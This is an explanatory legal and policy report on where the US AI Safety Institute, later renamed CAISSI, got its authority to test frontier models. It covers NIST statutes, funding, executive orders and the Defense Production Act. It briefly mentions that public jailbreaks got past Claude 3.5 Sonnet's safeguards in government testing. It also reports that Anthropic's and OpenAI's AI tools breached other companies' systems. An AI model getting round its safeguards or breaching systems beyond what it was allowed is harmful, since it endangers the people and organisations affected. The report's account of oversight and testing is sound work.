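# The legal authority behind the US AI Safety Institute's role as industry's testing contact

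## The institute, its testing and where a federal agency's power comes from

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 to evaluate the most capable artificial intelligence models and write guidance on their risks. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25 (the 2024 memorandum), which made the institute the government's primary point of contact for AI companies willing to have their models tested. The Trump administration kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the center) in June 2025. By late October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

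Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems near the best performance of their time. NIST publishes measurements, test methods and voluntary standards. It does not regulate the companies that build frontier models, and it has no general power to license products or fine their makers. It is therefore not obvious who could give one of its offices the job of dealing with frontier developers for the whole government, or whether that office could make a developer do anything. NIST answers the second question on its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the center's agreements with developers as voluntary. Who could assign the job, and how secure the assignment was, is harder to determine because the role rested on several legal instruments of unequal strength.

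### The founding

Officials announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 order). Their statements differed on whether it already existed. Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) said in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the US embassy in London, that she and Biden "have established" it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) said the administration "is establishing" the institute "inside NIST". The Department of Commerce (2023) said that, at Biden's direction, it "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the duties the 2023 order had assigned to the department.

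The tenses differ because no statute set a date for the institute's creation. The administration announced the office and then built it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the plan the same day at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and she sounded as if she were asking for help. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* quotes her telling academics and companies that "the private sector must step up".

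By November 17 the department was hosting an institute workshop at its headquarters, and NIST (2023) published the speaker's prepared welcoming remarks. Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024. Even then, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* was inconsistent, stating in one sentence that the institute "will be established" and in another that it "was established".

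The Department of Commerce announced the institute in November 2023, though some press accounts wrongly put its creation in late 2024. Commerce's release is undated, but it refers to the executive order of "earlier this week", and Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)* dates it to November 1, 2023. The error probably comes from the 2024 memorandum, which, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), "formally designates" the institute as industry's primary contact. A senior official also called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". But the same official, quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, listed work the institute had already done, including guidance for developers and voluntary testing agreements with companies. About a week after the memorandum came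 out, Commerce reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute over the previous year.

The institute answered to the director of NIST, who answered to the secretary of commerce, who answered to the president. The White House expected the institute to write guidelines, build benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) and run evaluations. It left enforcement to other agencies and expected regulators to use the institute's technical guidance when they considered rules and enforcement.

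### What testing a model involves

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its release. At that stage nobody outside the company has the model, so an outside tester needs the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access.

The institute relied on developers' consent to test their models. In 2024 it and the UK AI Safety Institute tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which its developer, Anthropic, released on October 22, two days before the memorandum. Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They asked it sets of questions, had it carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and attacked it with jailbreaks, which are inputs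 that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

The model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the institute's comparison models solved 35 percent. The gap was one challenge, and NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model mostly scored well below human experts, though it sometimes beat them when it had access to bioinformatics tools. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

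The two institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. The US institute had no legal power to delay the release, whatever the test results.

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency can do only what some law lets it do. The strongest legal basis is a statute, an act of Congress, which can create an office, give it duties and let it impose requirements on private companies, with penalties for breaking them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Carmakers have to meet those standards because a 1966 act of Congress provided for binding ones. NIST has no comparable power over AI models.

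Congress commonly passes an authorization, which lets a program exist and may cap its spending, and then a separate appropriation, which provides the money. The Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation. An agency can often pay for a new office out of a broad appropriation for its existing work, so an office can operate for years even if no statute names it. Expanding such an office is harder. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. CSIS, a Washington research organization, saw a similar limit in the 2024 memorandum's plans for AI data centers and power supply, because the executive branch could do little to increase the funding without new budget legislation.

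Congress rarely gives powers directly to an office as small as the institute. It gives them to a secretary or an agency head, who can usually delegate them to subordinates. The institute therefore held only the Commerce and NIST powers that its superiors delegated to it. They could delegate only powers they had, and they could take them back. This leaves such an office exposed to decisions made above it. ABC News reported that the center got a new director in April 2026 and lost that director within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

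The president, at the top of this chain, can tell officials how to use the discretion that statutes leave them. These directions can set priorities and deadlines, but they cannot give officials power over private companies that Congress has not granted. In August 2026, for example, the Trump administration finalized tests of how well the most advanced models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that these tests too were voluntary. President Donald Trump had given his own team an instruction in June, whereas Anthropic received an invitation to a meeting.

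Presidential direction can also be informal. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the administration could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement would not give the center power to require anything more of companies.

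An agency can sometimes get by contract what it cannot command, if a statute lets it sign one. The usual form at NIST is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. The center has one with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale has evaluated roughly 30 frontier models. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the testing expertise. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and only to the terms they accept. Those terms can change with the people in charge. In 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships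 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they build on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

### Orders, memoranda and regulations

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry on a 2025 AI order explains that an executive order has a number, cites the authority the president relies on and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Federal Register published the 2023 order as *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and the 2026 order, which set up a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release, as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

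A recent order on vocabulary shows the limits of a presidential instruction to agencies. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies had to change their letters, websites and reports. The order did not change the statutory definition of AI, because a president cannot amend a statute. Instead, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applied only as far as the law allows. Newspapers and AI companies can keep using the old term.

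An executive order can affect private parties more directly when Congress has already given the president power over them. With economic sanctions, for example, the order imposes the sanction, but a company that violates it faces penalties because a statute provides for them.

A presidential memorandum, like an executive order, is an instruction to officials, but it is less formal. It is not numbered with the executive orders, the president does not always have to publish it, and parts of it may be secret. An official on the National Security Council staff said in June 2024 that part of the coming AI memorandum would remain classified. CSIS counted federal agencies as that memorandum's first audience because it gave them specific tasks. AI companies were another audience, but for them the memorandum explained what the government wanted from the private sector. It required the institute to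 deal with companies, which had no matching duty under the memorandum.

A regulation can bind the public, and people who break it can face penalties. An agency issues it under a power granted by statute, usually after publishing a proposal and considering comments. Much of what NIST publishes goes through a similar process but does not itself bind the public. For example, NIST is now taking comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. A developer that ignores the final guidance will not, for that reason alone, have broken the law.

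These instruments also differ in how easily they can be undone. To repeal a regulation, an agency generally has to go through the comment process again, and only Congress can repeal a statute. A president can cancel a predecessor's order or memorandum with a signature. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into statute, has objected to "every successive administration" having to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported.

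### Timeline

- November 1, 2023: The Department of Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute.
- August 29, 2024: The institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- October 24, 2024: Biden signs the 2024 memorandum.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- June 2025: The Department of Commerce renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the 2026 order.
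- June 5, 2026: The Trump administration rescinds the 2024 memorandum.
- August 3, 2026: A White House official says that the voluntary cybersecurity tests are final.
- December 2026: The center, now called CAISSI, is taking comments on its draft uplift guidance, with a deadline of February 22, 2027.

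## What Congress had already authorized NIST to do

No statute names the AI Safety Institute or the center that succeeded it, so any authority they have from Congress must come from laws about NIST as a whole. Three of those laws matter here. NIST's organic act, which dates from 1901, lists the agency's functions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, added a section on AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a subsection on testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. These provisions are now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, and "the Institute" in them means NIST, not the AI Safety Institute.

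The table compares the operative words of each law with three parts of the institute's later role.

| Provision | Operative words | Testing a company's unreleased model | Giving security advice | Speaking for other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic act (15 U.S.C. 272) | "is authorized to"; "may, among other things" | Not mentioned, but general terms on test methods and contracts can cover it if the company agrees | Yes: "to advise government and industry" | No, only coordination on standards |
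| 2020 act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) | "shall advance"; "shall support"; "may support" | Not mentioned; covers research on benchmarks, audits and security | Yes, through guidelines and best practices | No |
| 2022 testbed provision (15 U.S.C. 278h-1(g)) | "may establish" | Possible, if the company supplies the model | Indirectly, by finding weaknesses | No, though NIST is to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate" |

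### What the general words can cover

The broadest grant is in section 272(b), which authorizes the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, "to take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of NIST's organic act. Under that subsection, NIST may help industry make its products reliable and develop "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems". Subsection (c) adds research in computer science and any similar activity that the director thinks appropriate.

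Only one item on these lists comes close to describing an outside party's unreleased product. NIST may evaluate promising inventions and "other novel technical concepts submitted by inventors and small companies". The clause is meant to find and support ideas with commercial promise, so it hardly fits a dangerous-capability test of a model from one of the world's most valuable companies. To run such a test, NIST has to combine its general work on test methods with its power to sign contracts. Congress widened the contracting power in the CHIPS and Science Act, which let NIST enter "other transactions" as well as ordinary contracts and research agreements, on whatever terms it considers appropriate. This change was probably more useful than the testbed provision to an office that could work only with a company's consent.

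The AI section of the U.S. Code is more specific. It requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and to support technical standards that promote trustworthy systems. The parts closest to model testing are optional. The director "may" support research on auditing, benchmarks, and the ability of AI systems "to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks".

Those last words describe a jailbreak test well, so when the institute attacked the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it was doing roughly what Congress had described four years earlier. Its tests of the model's abilities in biology and hacking fit Congress's list less clearly. They measured what a person might do with a model that works as intended, whereas most of the items on the list concern whether an AI system is itself secure, accurate and fair. The word "safety" in the list could cover these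 tests, and so could the final item, "all other areas deemed by the Director to be critical" to trustworthy AI. A director who relied on that item would be using discretion that Congress plainly granted, but a later director could stop testing for biological and hacking risks without any change in the law.

The testbed provision similarly allows the director to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to examine "the vulnerabilities and conditions that may lead to failure" in AI systems or to attacks on them. NIST could examine an unreleased model in one. Congress told NIST to coordinate with the private sector on this work but did not require any company to supply a model.

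Security advice is the easiest part of the role to justify. NIST's listed functions include advising government and industry on "scientific and technical problems," and section 272(c) separately allows it to support security measures for software and cloud computing. An institute scientist therefore had solid legal authority to tell Anthropic how a jailbreak had worked.

Speaking for other agencies is the hardest role to base on NIST's existing authority. The secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, may serve as the president's principal adviser on standards policy. NIST may also help federal agencies share information about standards and coordinate their technical standards work with that of the private sector. These clauses are all about standards. They don't let NIST negotiate with an AI company for the Defense Department or the Energy Department, or require those departments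 to approach companies through NIST. The president therefore had to act to make one office industry's first contact for the whole government.

### Powers that Congress left out

The AI section uses the word "voluntary" six times, to describe the standards NIST may support, the risk management framework it had to write, and the arrangements under which companies and agencies might share data. Congress also barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products or services. Neither the AI section nor section 272 gives NIST power to inspect an AI developer, subpoena its records or license its models.

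NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the statutes on which the agency relies. One of the firmer powers they grant applies when a product is sold in too many weights and measures. NIST may ask manufacturers to take part in a voluntary standard, and if the industry does not adopt it, Congress receives a report. Another law on the list created National Construction Safety Teams within NIST to respond to building emergencies, and Congress has given the agency money to investigate building failures. Congress has therefore been willing to assign investigations to NIST, but it has passed no comparable law for AI.

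The AI section also doesn't limit how regulators may use information that companies give NIST. Congress included such a limit in 2014, when it told NIST to help develop voluntary ways of reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that companies provide for that work to regulate those companies. That protection covers only the 2014 program, so a developer that gives the institute access to an unreleased model has to look for protection elsewhere, chiefly in the terms of its research agreement.

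Because the law provides only that NIST "may" test and "may" publish, NIST is also free to do less. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and nothing in the sections described here requires it to resume. The director must keep the Senate Commerce and House Science committees "fully and currently informed" of all NIST's activities, but the public may never see what the committees learn.

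Congress also did not make the center independent, though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The functions in section 272 belong to the secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The section once allowed the secretary to act through other officials as well, but Congress struck those words in 2007. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This arrangement looks odd given the 2007 change, because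 although a secretary can take advice from anyone, section 272 now has the secretary act only through the director of NIST.

### Whether general authority was enough

NIST's existing authority was arguably enough because the work is ordinary for the agency. NIST has long developed test methods and helped companies measure their products, and an AI model is another product that is difficult to measure. Because developers gave access voluntarily, the institute needed no power over them, only permission to do research, sign agreements and give advice. Congress had granted that permission before the institute existed. NIST seems to share this view. In its budget submission, it describes section 272 and the sections around it as the "basic authority" for its functions and activities, and it lists no statute written for the center.

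Congress has also knowingly funded the office. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 appropriations set aside money for the center by name, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. Such a statement is not itself law, and approving an office's budget does not give it new powers. But the statement makes it hard to argue that NIST was running the office without Congress's knowledge.

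The opposing argument is that the work changed in kind when it turned to national security. A House Science Committee (2026) hearing charter describes NIST's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and most of the functions listed in the organic act concern that mission. The center's agenda now goes well beyond it. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition with China over AI and protecting American AI from adversaries among the center's focus areas. The 2027 budget submission requests money to examine Chinese frontier models and to identify "national security threats" in AI systems. Studying a rival country's models is closer to intelligence work than to helping a domestic manufacturer improve quality. Section 272 mentions agencies "with national security responsibilities" only as bodies that the director must consult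 about cyber risks to infrastructure. Congress did not ask NIST, in that section or in the AI section, to judge whether a company's product endangers the country.

The objection fairly describes what Congress has and has not considered, but it would be difficult to turn into a lawsuit, because a developer that agreed to be tested has little to complain about. A challenge to the center's spending is more plausible. The main research appropriation pays for the "necessary expenses" of NIST, so an expense for work outside the agency's functions would be improper. Given the catch-all clauses in both sections and Congress's evident knowledge of the center, such a challenge would probably fail against technical testing of models. It would have a better chance if the center took on tasks for other agencies that had little to do with measurement or standards.

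NIST's general authority was therefore adequate for voluntary testing and advice, but weak support for anything more. It also left the office exposed to its superiors' decisions, which is one reason to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would do so.

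### The committee's letter of December 2023

On December 14, 2023, weeks after the institute was announced, six leaders of the same House committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers as Zoe Lofgren, Frank Lucas, Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Foushee and Jay Obernolte. It traces the institute to Biden's executive order of October 30.

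In the letter, the members were concerned that the institute might fund research by organizations outside government, and they wanted details of how it would choose and oversee them, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). Part of the background was a possible award to RAND, a research organization that also accepted money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The members told NIST that scientific merit and openness had to come first, and that recipients should meet the standards that apply to other federally funded research.

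A NIST spokesperson responded in the press that the agency was considering a competitive process for research connected with the institute and had not made any decisions, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). This source is a garbled repost of a news report, so it is reliable only for the gist.

In February 2024, three of the signers asked Congress for an additional $10 million to set up the institute. Stevens and Obernolte led the letter and Lofgren joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Their December complaint therefore seems to have been about how NIST would hand out grants, not an attempt to stop the institute.

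### The money, year by year

Four senators had made a similar request in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked Senate appropriators for $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, which ended that September.

Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that year but cut the agency's overall budget by nearly 12 percent, FedScoop reported. Stevens, however, told FedScoop that Congress had not granted the additional $10 million. Most likely, appropriators let NIST spend part of its smaller budget on the institute and added nothing for it. In that case, the institute's money came out of other NIST programs. Locascio told a House hearing that May that NIST had been "cutting to the bone" and would have to consider staff reductions if Congress adopted a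 further 6 percent cut, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

The institute's next $10 million came from outside NIST's annual appropriation. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to the government's own technology, awarded the money to the Commerce Department. Some of the fund's awards are in effect loans, but *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), from GSA, which houses the fund, called this one an "investment" and mentioned no repayment. Stevens called it a "one-time grant" and said AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

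Because of the fund's purpose, GSA justified the money by explaining that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that the institute would supply tools for doing so. GSA did not present the money as paying for checks on frontier developers, even though the institute was about to sign testing agreements with two of them.

For fiscal 2025, the 2020 act authorized $93.7 million for NIST's work under the AI section. Congress appropriated $51 million for AI at NIST, a little over half. NIST's budget submission shows that, across all its AI programs, it legally committed about $38 million of that within the year and employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The administration changed and the institute was renamed during the year. A larger appropriation alone would not have fixed the underspending, whatever the reason for it.

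The 2020 act authorized funding only through fiscal 2025, but the duties and powers in the section have no end date, and Congress continued to fund them. For fiscal 2026 it directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the center, so NIST could have given the center less. House supporters described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully. NIST now puts the center's base at $11 million.

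The administration proposed a total of $831.9 million for NIST in 2026, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress instead provided $1.85 billion, but most of the apparent growth went elsewhere. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that $663 million of the total was for projects that members of Congress chose, many of them construction outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

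For fiscal 2027 the administration has changed its mind about the center and wants to increase its funding by $16 million, to $27 million. (Gates and Szakal give $28 million.) It still wants to cut NIST's budget by more than half, to $854 million, and AI is the only program for which it proposes an increase. The center's increase would pay for 34 new positions, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking, and most of the scientists are budgeted at $144,000 to $169,000 a year. NIST employed the equivalent of about 82 people on all its AI work under the 2026 budget, but its budget submission does not count the center's staff separately. As a measure of success, NIST proposes to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, although the center has stopped publishing its research.

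Congress is still negotiating 2027 funding for science agencies, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The same law extended the Technology Modernization Fund, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, so the institute's one alternative source of money has also depended on short extensions.

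### The gap with Britain

If the center gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. Even the $27 million requested for 2027 would be only about a third of that. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because NIST spends another $45 million or so on AI outside the center, and the center can draw on that expertise. But much of that money funds standards and measurement research, while testing an unreleased model requires people who can attack it at short notice, often in the few weeks before launch.

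Critics have treated the shortfall as a danger to the country's competitive position as well as to safety. Stevens argued in 2024 that the lack of investment was hurting American competitiveness and long-term security. The House members who wrote to appropriators in 2026 similarly called NIST's AI work "critically important to maintaining the United States’ edge". The 2027 budget request now gives a similar justification for the center's increase, citing "rapidly expanding demands" on it to lead American testing of commercial AI systems.

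## Why the 2023 executive order left testing voluntary

Biden's 2023 executive order required AI developers only to report information. It directed the Department of Commerce to make the largest developers disclose their training plans and the results of their own safety tests. It also directed NIST to write testing guidelines, which developers could follow or ignore. Neither instruction allowed officials to demand a model and test it.

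### Guidelines from NIST, reports to Commerce

Section 4.1 gave the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce the guidelines. They had to cover the secure development of generative AI, ways of measuring harmful capabilities in hacking and biology, and procedures for red-teaming. The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers. NIST would write the procedures, and developers would run the tests. The Energy Department had to build its own tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, but this part of the order gave neither NIST nor the department the power to take a model from a company.

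Section 4.2 applied to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Officials cannot know what a model can do before it exists, so the order set an interim threshold based on computing power. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The secretary could change these numbers.

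Section 4.2 cited the Defense Production Act as its authority. This 1950 law gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information.

The two sections were connected because, once NIST had issued its voluntary red-teaming guidance, developers had to report how their models performed in tests based on it. The guidance would therefore have shaped the mandatory reports.

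The order never names the AI Safety Institute. It calls for an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board", but that was an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. The institute is connected to the order through the tasks in section 4.1, which Commerce said the institute would support.

### A training run above the threshold

Under the order, a company planning in spring 2024 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, had to tell Commerce about the run and how it would protect it from tampering. The company also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how it guarded them against theft.

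After training, the company had to report its red-team results. Until NIST's guidance came out, these included results from any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The company also had to describe what it had done about any problems.

Suppose testers at a company covered by section 4.2 found that its model gave a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. The company had to report the finding, but the section did not require it to give Commerce or the institute access to the model, or to wait for an official to read the report before releasing the model. Officials who thought the model's safeguards were too weak could say so, but the order gave them no way to make the company fix the flaw.

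The order is less clear about whether the company had to run tests at all. According to Chilson's *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), twenty state attorneys general read section 4.2 as requiring companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, went further at a March 2024 hearing, saying that developers of high-risk products would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). The order contains no such requirement. The attorneys general had a better case, because a duty to report performance in tests based on NIST's guidance might imply a duty to run them. But the interim wording covered only testing that the company "has conducted", so a company that had done none had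 no results to report.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce gave the reporting work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The public learned little about it. The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, could cite only the department's social media posts as evidence that reporting had begun.

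In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) bases the proposal on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". An earlier executive order had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to the bureau.

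The proposed rule differed from the 2023 order in several details:

| | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 gigabits per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |
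| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |
| Subjects | Training, model weights, red-team results | The same, plus "other information" on safety, reliability and national security risks |

A company planning a training run for August would have had to email the bureau by April 15. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm every quarter, for seven quarters, that it had stopped. *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a commentary by the law firm Hinckley Allen, warned that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

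The bureau's notice cites section 4.2(a)(i) of the order for all four subjects in the last row, but that section lists only three. The bureau added the catch-all for "other information" itself. The addition may still have been lawful, since section 705 covers whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, but it was the broadest part of the proposal and had the least support in the order.

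According to the bureau's notice, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and the new respondents together would have spent about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but the bureau had not issued one when Trump revoked the order.

### Why the bureau had the power

The order treated the two jobs differently. Section 4.1 directed the secretary to act through NIST's director, while section 4.2 named only the secretary, who could give the job to another part of the department.

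The bureau was the obvious choice because it already held the delegated power and regularly surveyed industries that matter to defense, under its own regulations and confidentiality rules. It also had an approved questionnaire. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office, and the bureau planned to use a number it already had.

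NIST's own statutes gave it no power comparable to that in the Defense Production Act. The secretary of commerce might have been able to delegate the act's power to NIST as well, but NIST would then have been asking companies to cooperate voluntarily while threatening to penalize them over their paperwork. Keeping enforcement separate from testing let the institute approach developers as a technical partner.

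### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

The attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in February 2024 that the order was "not about encouraging the production of anything". At the hearing the next month, Rep. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said this use of the act appeared to be illegal.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest case against the order's use of the act at that hearing. The act typically lets the government move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's line or pay for new productive capacity, and agencies have mostly used section 705 to find out where such capacity is needed. But the country had no shortage of AI, and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing rapidly. Chilson also considered the act an emergency power, and the order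 identified no emergency and set no end date for the reporting. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and Chilson argued that a president could not act before Congress did by referring generally to a 1950 law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, also argued that the order applied the act more broadly than its text and history supported.

Defenders could point to the wording of section 705, which covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The passage the bureau quoted does not require a shortage or a declared emergency. Congress has also widened the act well beyond military supplies. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, the act's definition of national defense now includes emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI called the arguments about production and emergencies "legally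 dubious".

The bureau's notice also explained the connection to defense production that Chilson had found missing. Makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI models in their products. The government therefore needed to know who was developing the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense work.

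The defenders have the better textual argument, at least for a survey, but their case is weaker for a permanent reporting system. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledged that earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one time, and that the bureau had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. The connection to defense production is also weak when the question is whether a commercial chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen. The bureau answered that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models. That reasoning could cover almost any dangerous technology, and Chilson raised this concern when he told the hearing that the order offered "no limiting principle". No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

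Rep. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order on different grounds, arguing that the president had to act because Congress was passing almost nothing. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the hearing that Biden had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction explains the choice politically, but it does not give a president statutory power.

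Biden's use of the act became relevant again in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Hegseth probably had in mind Title I, the act's main power to compel companies, whereas Biden had used only the power to gather information. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all, but it did not show that every demand under the act would be lawful.

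### What compulsory testing would have needed

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a power to demand access to a model in another part of section 705, which allows the president to inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". A government lawyer could argue that a model on a company's servers is property and that testing it is a form of inspection. That argument is not absurd, but it would be risky, because the inspection would have to help administer the act, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes in June 2024. Even if the argument succeeded, the government would gain access to the model but no power to delay its release or order a fix.

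Title I might go further. The Institute for Law & AI described a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. It called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the title and thought it unlikely. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* was more optimistic about what the White House could do with the act and with emergency economic powers. But the Institute for Law & AI concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. The act is also temporary, so a testing program that depended on it would have needed regular renewal. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress then extended it to September 2026.

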